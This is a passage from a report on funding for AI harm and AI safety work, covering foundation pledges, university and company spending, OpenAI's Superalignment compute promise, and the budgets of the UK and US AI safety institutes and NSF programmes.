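| Data & Society | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public debate on AI |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | AI infrastructure for civil society |

The MacArthur Foundation calls these grants representative, although they add up to the full $10 million. Much of the money pays for policy advice, meetings and public debate, and less pays for studies of particular harms such as the hospital audit by Obermeyer and colleagues.

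If Humanity AI's ten members contributed equally, each would have to give $10 million a year to reach $500 million in five years. MacArthur's batch of grants equals one year of that share. The coalition is on schedule only if the other nine members have made grants of similar size, or if a few of them have given much more.

Some of those grants could be easy to miss. In September 2026 Mellon gave Emory University $1.8 million for ethical AI research, education and community partnerships (Emory News, *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research*, 2026). The project would fit Humanity AI's interest in education and the humanities, but a count based on Humanity AI's own announcements could leave it out. A count based on searching Mellon's grants for the word "AI" might include grants that Mellon doesn't count toward the pledge.

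### The first pooled grants

The pooled fund's announcement of May 2026 had three parts.

| Part of the announcement | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten organizations, $500,000 each | $5 million | Awarded in May |
| AI Civics | $3 million | Awarded in May |
| Open call | $10 million | Applications closed on 21 October |
| Total | $18 million | |

AI Civics is a project to give communities a say in how AI is built and used. Data & Society leads it with the Digital Public Library of America. They are two of the twelve grantee organizations in the Ford Foundation announcement.

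Five of the ten $500,000 grants clearly support work on harms that AI causes. AI Now works on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, the Center for Democracy and Technology on civil rights, and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice on accountability and repair for digital harms. TechEquity works on the economic consequences of the technology industry, and DAIR on AI's effects on marginalized groups. The Pulitzer Center's grant for reporting on AI could reasonably be counted as a sixth.

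The other four are harder to classify. The Council on Foreign Relations works on AI policy for the United States and the world, which could include catastrophic risks. The Partnership on AI brings companies, academics and campaigners together for joint research. Student Defense will write guidance for colleges that are adopting AI, and Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. By a strict definition, between $2.5 million and $3 million of the $8 million clearly funds work on present harms. A looser definition that includes AI Civics and the Partnership on AI raises the total to about $6.5 million.

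The pooled and aligned grants also went to some of the same organizations. AI Now received $2.5 million from the two sources and the Pulitzer Center received $1.5 million. Data & Society received $500,000 from MacArthur and leads the $3 million AI Civics project. These separate grants total $7.5 million of the $18 million that MacArthur and the pooled fund have together awarded, so a large part of the traceable money has gone to a few established groups.

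That $18 million consists of $8 million in pooled grants and MacArthur's $10 million, and is 3.6% of the $500 million pledge. It excludes the open call and is a different sum from the $18 million headline figure in May. If the foundations were spending the pledge evenly, they would have given about $117 million in the nearly 14 months to early December 2026.

The gap doesn't mean that the foundations have broken their promise, because members' other aligned grants could account for much of it. Humanity AI also had no executive director until July 2026, when it hired Beth Goldberg from Jigsaw, a technology group within Google. In Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026), the network's chief executive described Humanity AI as moving "from commitment to action".

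### The open call

The open call invited US nonprofits to propose projects led by people affected by AI, such as workers, teachers, students and artists. It covers education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. It leaves out democracy and security, which include much of the established work on surveillance, elections and automated credit decisions.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. At those sizes, $10 million could pay for 10 to 133 projects. Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any winners by early December.

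Applicants could propose AI guidelines for schools, audits of AI systems, campaigns against surveillance at work, or AI tools that communities design and control. The call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI or promote particular AI products. It also excludes projects that are mainly research, so it will add little to a count of academic papers.

The grant terms also complicate yearly totals. Humanity AI intends to pay grants up front where it can, so a three-year project chosen this winter might receive all its money in 2027 and spend it until about 2030. Counting payments would put the whole sum in 2027, while counting work done would spread it over three years.

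### Philanthropy that pays for using AI

A third group of grants pays people to use AI for other good purposes. Announcements often describe them with phrases such as "AI for good" or "public interest", so anyone searching press releases could easily count them in the present-harm total.

The main example is the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which made 149 AI grants in 13 countries in 2025, worth more than $75 million. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) describes some of the recipients. Digital Green uses AI to give farming advice to smallholders, Direct Relief uses machine learning to forecast humanitarian medical needs, and a United Nations office is developing blueprints for centres to help narrow the AI divide.

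One way to sort such grants is to ask whether anyone would still want the project if AI caused no harm. An audit of a biased hiring system would then have no purpose. Smallholders would still need better farming advice, so Digital Green's project is better described as using AI to address an agricultural problem. Most of the McGovern grants don't count as present-harm work by this test, and they aren't meant to prevent catastrophes either.

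The United Nations grant doesn't count as present-harm work here because that category covers harms that AI systems cause, not a lack of access to AI. One could reasonably argue that unequal access is itself a harm, since countries without the technology may fall further behind. A broader definition would move some of McGovern's money into the present-harm total, though probably not grants like the one to Direct Relief.

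Several funders have committed money to work like McGovern's. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others announced in July 2025 that they would spend $1 billion over 15 years, or about $67 million a year, on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers, social workers and similar staff. The OpenAI Foundation has also made two rounds of grants to community nonprofits. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation announced a separate $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI.

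For 2025, McGovern's grants, one year of the Gates and Ballmer plan, and the $40.5 million that the OpenAI Foundation gave nonprofits in December come to about $180 million. Adding this to the yearly amount that Humanity AI pledged would almost triple it. The donors behind this money also differ from most foundations that fund work on AI's harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted in 2023 that donors with technology fortunes tended to emphasize AI's benefits, while foundations without them tended to focus on its dangers. Clear exceptions include Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving's main donors.

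The largest pledge in this area cannot be converted into a yearly figure. Fortune (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion in October 2025 for health and for dealing with AI's effects, without saying when it would spend the money. The pledge is more than 100 times larger than the 2023 coalition's, which also came without a spending schedule.

### The coalitions beside catastrophic-risk funders

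The next table lists promises, grants and payments separately. For the coalitions, the grants column includes only awards that a member or the pooled fund has announced with amounts. For catastrophic-risk funders, it gives the ranges from the previous section, which count grants in the year funders committed them.

| | Pledged, per year | Grants traced | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 coalition | No period given; $67 million if spread over three years | About $6 million in 2023–24, from one member | Not published |
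| Humanity AI | $100 million | $18 million since October 2025 | Not published |
| Catastrophic-risk funders | No joint pledge | $420–550 million in 2025; $1.1–1.8 billion in 2026 | Coefficient Giving alone: perhaps $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026 |

Coefficient Giving hasn't published its yearly payments for this work, so the last two figures are rough estimates. They assume that it pays half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next, and they are based on commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Some grants run for three years, which would lower both figures.

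The table leaves out two public-interest funds. The European AI & Society Fund distributed about $2.7 million in 2025, too little to affect the comparison. Current AI, launched in Paris in 2025, combines money from philanthropies, governments and companies.

The figures for catastrophic risk come from people who searched grant databases and asked funders for their totals. Nobody has done the same for the ten members of Humanity AI, whose traceable grants come from a few press releases. This difference makes it misleading to compare the entries in the grants column, where the 2025 total for catastrophic-risk funders is more than 20 times the amount listed for Humanity AI since its launch.

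A generous estimate assumes that Humanity AI's members spend the full $100 million a year, that the 2023 coalition's $200 million was all new and was spent over three years, and that all of both went to work on present harms. With the European fund, that comes to about $170 million a year. Catastrophic-risk funders still committed at least 2.5 times as much in 2025, and between six and ten times as much in 2026. Coefficient Giving's estimated payments for 2025 alone also exceed $170 million.

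Funding for catastrophic risk took the lead only recently. In 2024 donors gave between $91 million and $196 million to reduce that risk, depending on whose figure for Coefficient Giving one uses. The 2023 coalition's $200 million would have come to $67 million that year on a three-year schedule or $100 million on a two-year one, so it is uncertain which field received more in 2024. When the coalition announced its $200 million in November 2023, the sum was more than four times the $46 million in AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy published for that year.

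The coalition figures leave out some of the money for work on present harms. Foundations outside the two groups fund this work, and a civil rights organization may spend part of a general grant on AI without anyone recording it as AI funding. But to match even the low estimate for catastrophic risk, these other sources would have needed to supply at least $250 million in 2025, almost four times the roughly $65 million in grants that The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed for all the years up to mid-2023. For 2026 they would have needed to supply more than $900 million, nearly twice what Humanity AI's members promised for five years.

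## How much do universities and companies contribute?

Counts of foundation grants leave out spending by universities and companies, which employ most AI researchers. A professor who audits hiring software draws a university salary, may pay students from a general government research grant and may also have a gift from Google. None of that money appears in a list of foundation grants for work on AI's harms. For catastrophic risk, the largest missing amount is probably what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers and the expensive computing they use. Nobody has published a total for either kind of spending, so only partial measures are available.

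### Who pays for academic work

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, traced the funding of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences through the acknowledgements, where authors usually name their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, public or non-profit bodies funded 51% of the papers and companies about 10%. The other 39% named no funder, but their authors were also paid, often through ordinary salaries, which people seldom acknowledge.

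The figures cover AI research in general, because Gnewuch and Ruas did not separate ethics papers from the rest. Their 10% for companies is also a lower bound. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) examined almost 11,000 papers from three conferences and found that authors rarely disclosed conflicts of interest.

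For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for records of funding from 14 large technology companies. The final version lists 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015. Public information showed whether 33 of them had ever received a grant or award from a company, and 19 of those 33 (58%) had.

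The share among all 49 professors would be 39% if none of the other 16 had taken company money, and 71% if all of them had. Under a looser test that also counts company-funded doctoral study and any past job, including internships and consulting, 32 of the 33 professors with known histories had a company tie.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this money gives companies influence over which questions academics ask. But their data suggest that companies were not singling out ethics. Among all professors working on AI, 48 of 83 (58%) had direct company funding, the same share as among those who wrote on ethics. On the looser test, the figures were 88% for AI professors and 97% for those who wrote on ethics, a difference of about three people in a group of 33. The survey did not record amounts, so a small award counts the same as a gift that pays for a whole laboratory.

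They also found that of 17 opinion articles about AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, ten (59%) had an author with company ties. Gnewuch and Ruas repeat the 59% as a figure for papers in top AI journals, which makes the result sound far broader than it is.

Companies have also sponsored FAccT, the main fairness conference. Google did so in each of the conference's first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook each did so in two of them. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites later research arguing that company influence led to conflicts of interest in FAccT's peer review.

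Some private gifts are large even compared with the foundation coalitions' pledges. USC's *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (2025) describes a $50 million donation by Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to Bowdoin College, in Maine, for research and teaching on AI ethics. The gift equals half of what Humanity AI's ten members together promised per year. USC presents it as part of a wave of corporate funding, but it came from an individual and went to a college, so counts of company or foundation money could miss it.

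Salaries are harder to count. If each of the 49 professors spends a fifth of their time on ethics and costs the university $250,000 a year, the four computer science departments contribute about $2.5 million a year. Both inputs are guesses, but the result is close to the $2.7 million that the European AI & Society Fund distributed in 2025. Adding doctoral students, other universities, and departments of law, sociology and philosophy would make the total many times larger. Universities therefore probably contribute more to present-harm work than the small grants traced so far, though nobody has measured how much more.

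### Responsible-AI teams

Large technology companies employ people to look for bias, privacy problems and other harms in their own products, often under the name "responsible AI". Several companies cut or reorganized these teams in 2022 and 2023. Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganization in October 2022. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had split up its responsible-AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI.

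Teams disappeared in these cases, but the work may not have shrunk. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and Meta's staff could have continued similar work in product groups. To settle the question, companies would have to publish how many people they employ on such work each year, and none appears to do so.

Publications give some support to the idea of a decline. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. These made up roughly 15–18% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12–13% of the universities', depending on whether their total for all generative AI research already includes the safety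 papers. Companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics still pay attention to ethics and bias.

"Only" is probably too strong. The sample covers mostly text models, so it would miss a company's study of bias in face recognition. The researchers also did not collect papers from Meta's website, and companies may fix biased products without publishing anything. Still, the change the researchers found is consistent with the closures, and outsiders cannot easily check unpublished work.

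Some company research on how people experience AI today is not about bias. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how the company's Claude models affect the way people think, work and relate to one another. In March 2026 the company published what nearly 81,000 users said they wanted from AI and feared about it. The team also uses its findings to improve Claude, so part of its cost is product development, and outsiders cannot tell how much.

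### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known public commitment to catastrophic-risk work inside a company was in computing power (compute) rather than dollars. In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than humans, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team. They all said the team never received anything close to 20% and managers repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. Most said the shortage worsened after the board tried and failed to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said it was there from the start. OpenAI did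 not answer Kahn's questions. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The wording was also ambiguous. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units in total, or five a year over four years, but it could also have meant 20 units every year, or 80 in total. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that the company could also have given 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth, so no one could have called the promise broken before 2027.

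The promise was tied to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would also become a smaller share of the company's total if that total grew. If OpenAI had ten times as much compute by the fourth year, the five units would be 0.5% of it.

In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said that it had meant the 20% for safety work across the whole company. That makes the promise even harder to check, because such work can include reducing present harms, for example by filtering a chatbot's harmful answers. The Superalignment team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and McAleese's table for 2024 includes $9.9 million of grants to outsiders under the team's name. OpenAI has never published how much compute the team used.

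The team was not the only one to go. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports testimony by former employee Rosie Campbell that OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team at the end of 2024 and offered the members a chance to find other jobs in the company. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most tasks.)

### What companies disclosed in 2026

A former researcher told Fortune (2024) that departures had cut OpenAI's AGI safety staff from about 30 to 16. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there worked on safety. The figure of 200 comes from a copy of The Verge's live coverage, thevergetoday.pages.dev's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026).

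The two numbers can't be used to show a trend because they cover different groups. The first covers people concerned with long-term risks from very capable AI, while Kolter's 200 include staff who build guardrails, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate misuse. Kolter also said that other teams had taken over some of the research from the two teams OpenAI closed.

Anthropic published a more precise figure in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers report how they divide their compute, and gave the company's own numbers as an example. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

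Anthropic's six percent is less than a third of the share OpenAI promised, but it covers a single week of research computing, while OpenAI's was a share of all the computing it had secured. That week could also have been unusual, for example if a large training run was under way. Each company also decides for itself what to call safety. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that looks for unexpected behaviour in models but also designs the character of its commercial assistant. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor these measurements, which would help with the problem of definitions.

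Even without dollar figures, the share of compute that companies give to safety shows how much they could be spending on it. A company that spent $7 billion a year on research computing and gave 6% of it to safety would be spending $420 million, as much as the low estimate for all philanthropy on catastrophic risk in 2025. Spending on that scale is plausible for the biggest developers, and salaries would be extra. I think in-house safety work at the leading companies, broadly defined, probably cost more than all the philanthropic grants in 2025. It is unclear how much of that work would meet a strict definition of catastrophic-risk work.

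Companies give much less to outside researchers, and some of that money, such as their part of the AI Safety Fund's $3 million in 2024, is already in the philanthropic totals. On present harms, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were among the founders of the Partnership on AI in 2016, which Humanity AI now helps to fund. Amazon has also shared the cost of a $20 million fairness programme with the National Science Foundation, which belongs under government spending.

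### How much of what companies publish is about safety?

Few budgets are available, but publications can serve as a rough substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model estimated from each item's title alone the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work changed.

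Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The results are shown as curves on a chart, without a single percentage for each company. These trends differ from what the companies' reputations suggest, since people in the field usually rank Anthropic first for its attention to safety.

The OpenAI trend is based on an average of about six posts a year. In a year with six posts, reclassifying one changes that year's share by 17 percentage points. Titles can also be misleading, because a post about a new model may contain pages of safety tests. The author notes that Anthropic's share could have declined because its product teams started to post more, even if its safety staff did as much as before.

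Comparisons between the companies are weaker still, because a blog post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in an index of papers. The author thinks Google DeepMind's figure is the closest of the three to the share of researchers' time spent on safety. Companies also have good commercial reasons to keep their best training methods secret and less reason to hide safety results, so safety's share of publications could be much higher than its share of the budget.

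### Is academia already doing much of the safety work?

Counts of catastrophic-risk work usually include only people who say they are working on it. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, argued that this leaves out a great deal. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 computer scientists worked on AI in academia. Even if only a very small share of their work helps to control very advanced AI, it could rival the contribution of the tiny group who worked on the problem directly. For example, a method for seeing why a neural network gave a particular answer could help with both today's products and future systems.

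Leech's formula for the relevant share of academic work is:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that improves capabilities.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- S is the share of AI work that is directly about short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem.

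Leech then assumed that a unit of this adjacent work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the problem.

In an example with invented inputs, C is 70%, CS is 10%, S is 5% and SL is 10%. The first term is 0.7% and the second is 0.5%, so 1.2% of academic work is relevant. In a field of 90,000 people, that equals 1,080 researchers, who count as 216 direct researchers after the 80% discount. Leech cited a review that found about 110 AI researchers publishing on safety in 2019, so on these inputs academia contributed about twice as much as the dedicated field.

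In a comment, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave Leech a roughly 30% chance of being right about the relative contributions. Shlegeris thought the core problems need people who are trying to solve them, and estimated that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work when weighted by value. If that field was 110 people, everyone else did the equivalent of 47 people's work. For 1,080 academics to contribute that much, their work has to be discounted by about 96%.

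| SL, the overlap between short-term and long-term safety | Relevant academics | Worth after an 80% discount | Worth after a 96% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,080 | 216 | 43 |
| 5% | 540 | 108 | 22 |
| 1% | 108 | 22 | 4 |

SL appears in both terms of the formula, so halving it halves the answer. If short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, as some researchers believe, SL is close to zero and academia's huge size makes almost no difference. Leech accepts this and calls his range of estimates vast.

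Another commenter objected that the same reasoning would work for almost any cause. Universities employ a great many people who study animals, but few would conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. Leech had listed nine useful academic results from about two decades, and Shlegeris responded by naming two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across.

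I find the objection about productivity more persuasive than the one about animals, because Leech applies a discount and the dispute is over its size. Even Leech thought AI safety was still highly neglected relative to its importance. His inputs are also six years old, and both groups have grown since, so his ratio can't be applied to 2026.

Nobody appears to have done the same calculation for present harms. The adjacent fields would include labour economics, discrimination law, media studies and statistics, and many of their researchers already study the same harms when AI isn't the cause. A smaller discount would be easier to defend for these fields, because methods for detecting bias in human hiring decisions can often be applied to software. The total could be very large, but it would depend just as heavily on a guess about the overlap.

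## What do governments spend?

Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas examined, mostly through ordinary research grants not labeled as ethics or safety. Since 2023 several governments have also set up safety institutes, whose separate budgets anyone can look up. Public money for work on present harms usually passes through research councils, universities and regulators, few of which publish a separate figure for AI.

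Official figures also come in several forms. A budget is a plan, and a department may spend more or less than planned. In the United States, the president requests a budget and Congress then passes an appropriation, which is legal permission to spend.

### The UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. DSIT described this as the cost of maintaining current operations. With 2% inflation, £60 million in 2029–30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026–27 prices. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and might not match the final accounts.

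That plan changed after a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, without specifying the period. If the government spreads the money over the three years from April 2027, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement to security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused during testing earlier in 2026.

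The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems. With the institute's share, the total is £415 million. The government also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, which would come to £40 million over four years, about a tenth of that total.

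Most of the biosecurity money is hard to count as work on catastrophic AI risk. The largest part, £100 million, will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. Such a laboratory would be useful even if AI made no threat worse. OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are worth less than cash because the laboratory can spend them only with those two companies.

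The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). At £150,000 a year each, 100 staff would cost £15 million of the £66 million budget. The rest probably went on computing, other staff and grants to outside researchers, so a headcount would be a poor measure of the institute's size.

### The US centre

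The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, up to $10 million of this was for expanding the work through CAISI. That would leave at least $45 million for AI work elsewhere in NIST.

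The agency's own officials give a slightly higher figure for the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the centre's share of that funding would rise from 1.3% to 3.8%.

Congress had not approved the increase by early December 2026:

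- The House Appropriations Committee advanced its 2027 bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, as AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports. The House version gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, a little less than the president requested.
- The Senate committee released its bill in November. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate sum for the AI centre.
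- Federal agencies have been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Stopgap laws generally hold spending near the previous year's level, so the centre is probably still operating on about $11 million a year. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits funding, so even if the bill passes, appropriators would still have to provide the money.

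The centre has been renamed since the summer, and its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A count of its publications would therefore miss any new work by its staff.

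At October's exchange rate, the UK institute's £66 million was worth about $89 million, eight times the US centre's $11 million. In an April 2026 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories, including campaigners from both agendas, urged Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). Among them were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, and Public Knowledge, which campaigns for consumers' rights online. Both groups could expect to gain, since NIST also works on measuring ordinary failures of AI systems.

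### Canada, Australia, Europe and Asia

Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, and Australia A$29.9 million over four. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law on the makers of general-purpose models, has no comparable institute budget. The nearest figure is a 2025 tender worth €9.08 million for outside experts to help it assess risks over three years. The tender includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and wider effects on society, so it covers both catastrophic risk and present harms.

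Japan's institute is part of a government information-technology agency, and South Korea's is part of a state electronics research institute, so their costs are hard to separate from those of their parent organizations. The totals here exclude both institutes.

The British, American, Canadian, Australian and EU figures add up to about $115 million a year, using the UK's 2025–26 budget. Britain accounts for more than three-quarters of that. The total is about a quarter of the low estimate for philanthropic spending on catastrophic risk in 2025, $420 million.

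### What the new names changed

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and its early tests covered bias in model outputs as well as how useful models were to attackers. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse.

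The US government made a similar change that June, when it renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre was to be industry's main government contact for testing. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and helping with voluntary standards, according to SSTI, a group that follows US technology policy.

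American officials had begun to change the work on bias before they renamed the institute. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from an agreement with the institute's outside research partners. NIST asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", by which the administration mostly meant political slant in a model's answers. That is a different problem from the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the hospital algorithm. In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework, which many companies use.

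The US institute did the opposite of what civil rights groups had asked for in their letter to the Commerce Secretary. Neither government published what its institute had been spending on bias, so the amount of funding lost in the renaming is unknown. In Britain it may have been small, because security was already a large part of the institute's work. The clearest loss was that the best-known public bodies for testing AI stopped treating discrimination as part of their job.

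In its 2027 budget request, the US government gives testing for dangers a lower priority than faster innovation, wider use of American AI and "dominance" over foreign competitors. The request therefore doesn't simply favor work on catastrophic risk.

### How much of an institute's budget is catastrophic-risk work?

No institute publishes its spending by type of risk, and a strict definition of catastrophic risk would exclude part of every budget. The UK institute's work on fraud and child sexual abuse addresses crimes that people already use AI to commit. Work on cyberattacks is harder to classify, because criminals use AI for ordinary hacking today, while a future model might help someone shut down a power grid. Research on keeping control of advanced AI counts as work on catastrophic risk, as does most testing of whether models can help people make biological weapons.

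The US centre's remit is more mixed. Gates and Szakal list among its tasks tests for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, but also analysis of Chinese models and assessments of how fast AI is progressing. Finding a weakness in a Chinese model, for example, may protect American companies from spying rather than prevent a catastrophe.

My guess is that between 60% and 90% of the UK budget meets a strict definition, and perhaps half of the American one. That would put the UK's contribution in 2025–26 at $53–80 million and the US's at about $5 million. The $27 million range in the UK estimate is more than twice the US centre's whole budget. It would be hard to narrow even with the institute's accounts, because testers often use the same model access, computers and staff to examine several risks at once, and any rule for dividing those shared costs will be partly arbitrary.

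Part of the two budgets therefore goes to work on present harms, and counting all of the money as catastrophic-risk spending would overstate that spending. Very little of the money now concerns discrimination, lost jobs or privacy, the harms that most present-harm campaigners have in mind.

### Research programmes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run programmes for both agendas. In 2019 it started a programme with Amazon, and each promised up to $10 million over three years for university research on making AI systems fairer and easier to explain. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a two-year, $20 million programme for research on ensuring that machine-learning systems behave safely.

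The National Science Foundation (NSF) programmes on AI fairness and AI safety each have a headline figure of $20 million. Amazon provided half of the fairness money and Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the safety money, so NSF's own share was about $10 million for fairness and $15 million for safety. In January 2024, NSF and partners including the Ford Foundation, the Siegel Family Endowment and the McGovern Foundation announced $16 million for a third programme, on responsible design of technology. Adding NSF programmes to foundation grants would count some of this money twice, for both present harms and catastrophic risk.

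NSF also funds larger centres. In 2023 it announced a $20 million institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, led by the University of Maryland. Over five years, that is about $4 million a year, more than the European AI & Society Fund distributed in 2025. None of these sums is large for an agency with a budget of $8.75 billion in fiscal 2026.

In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that no longer fitted its priorities, and said it would stop supporting work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. By late May it had cancelled well over 1,000 grants, many for science education. The list of excluded topics mattered much more to present-harm research. It could cover studies of whether hiring software discriminates or how false stories spread online, but probably not studies of how to keep a robot from hitting people.

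The number of cancelled AI grants is uncertain. Trackers list cancelled awards by agency, university and title, so someone would have to read the descriptions to decide which ones dealt with harm from AI. The face value of a grant also overstates the loss. If NSF cancelled a three-year, $1 million grant after 18 months of even payments, the university would lose about $500,000. Some researchers got their funding back. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to restore cancelled grants at the University of California, so earlier counts are out of date.

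The fiscal 2027 budget could matter more than the cancellations. The president's request would cut NSF by about 55%, to $3.96 billion, and abolish its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which pays for much of the research on how people and institutions respond to new technology. The House bill would provide $7.0 billion and doesn't mention the directorate, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, a group that represents social scientists. The Senate bill would provide about $8.83 billion, and the committee explicitly rejected abolishing the directorate.

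The request would still concentrate money on AI, so technical safety research in computer science departments might survive cuts that would end a sociologist's study of AI in welfare offices. Even if Congress approves ample funding, it may not reach researchers promptly. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns against the cuts, describes growing concern in Congress that agencies are delaying, redirecting or failing to spend approved money.

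UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British research funder, announced £31 million in 2023 for Responsible AI UK, a network of universities. One of its councils also funds Bridging Responsible AI Divides, a six-year, £15.9 million programme that brings artists and humanities scholars into work on AI. The two total about £47 million.

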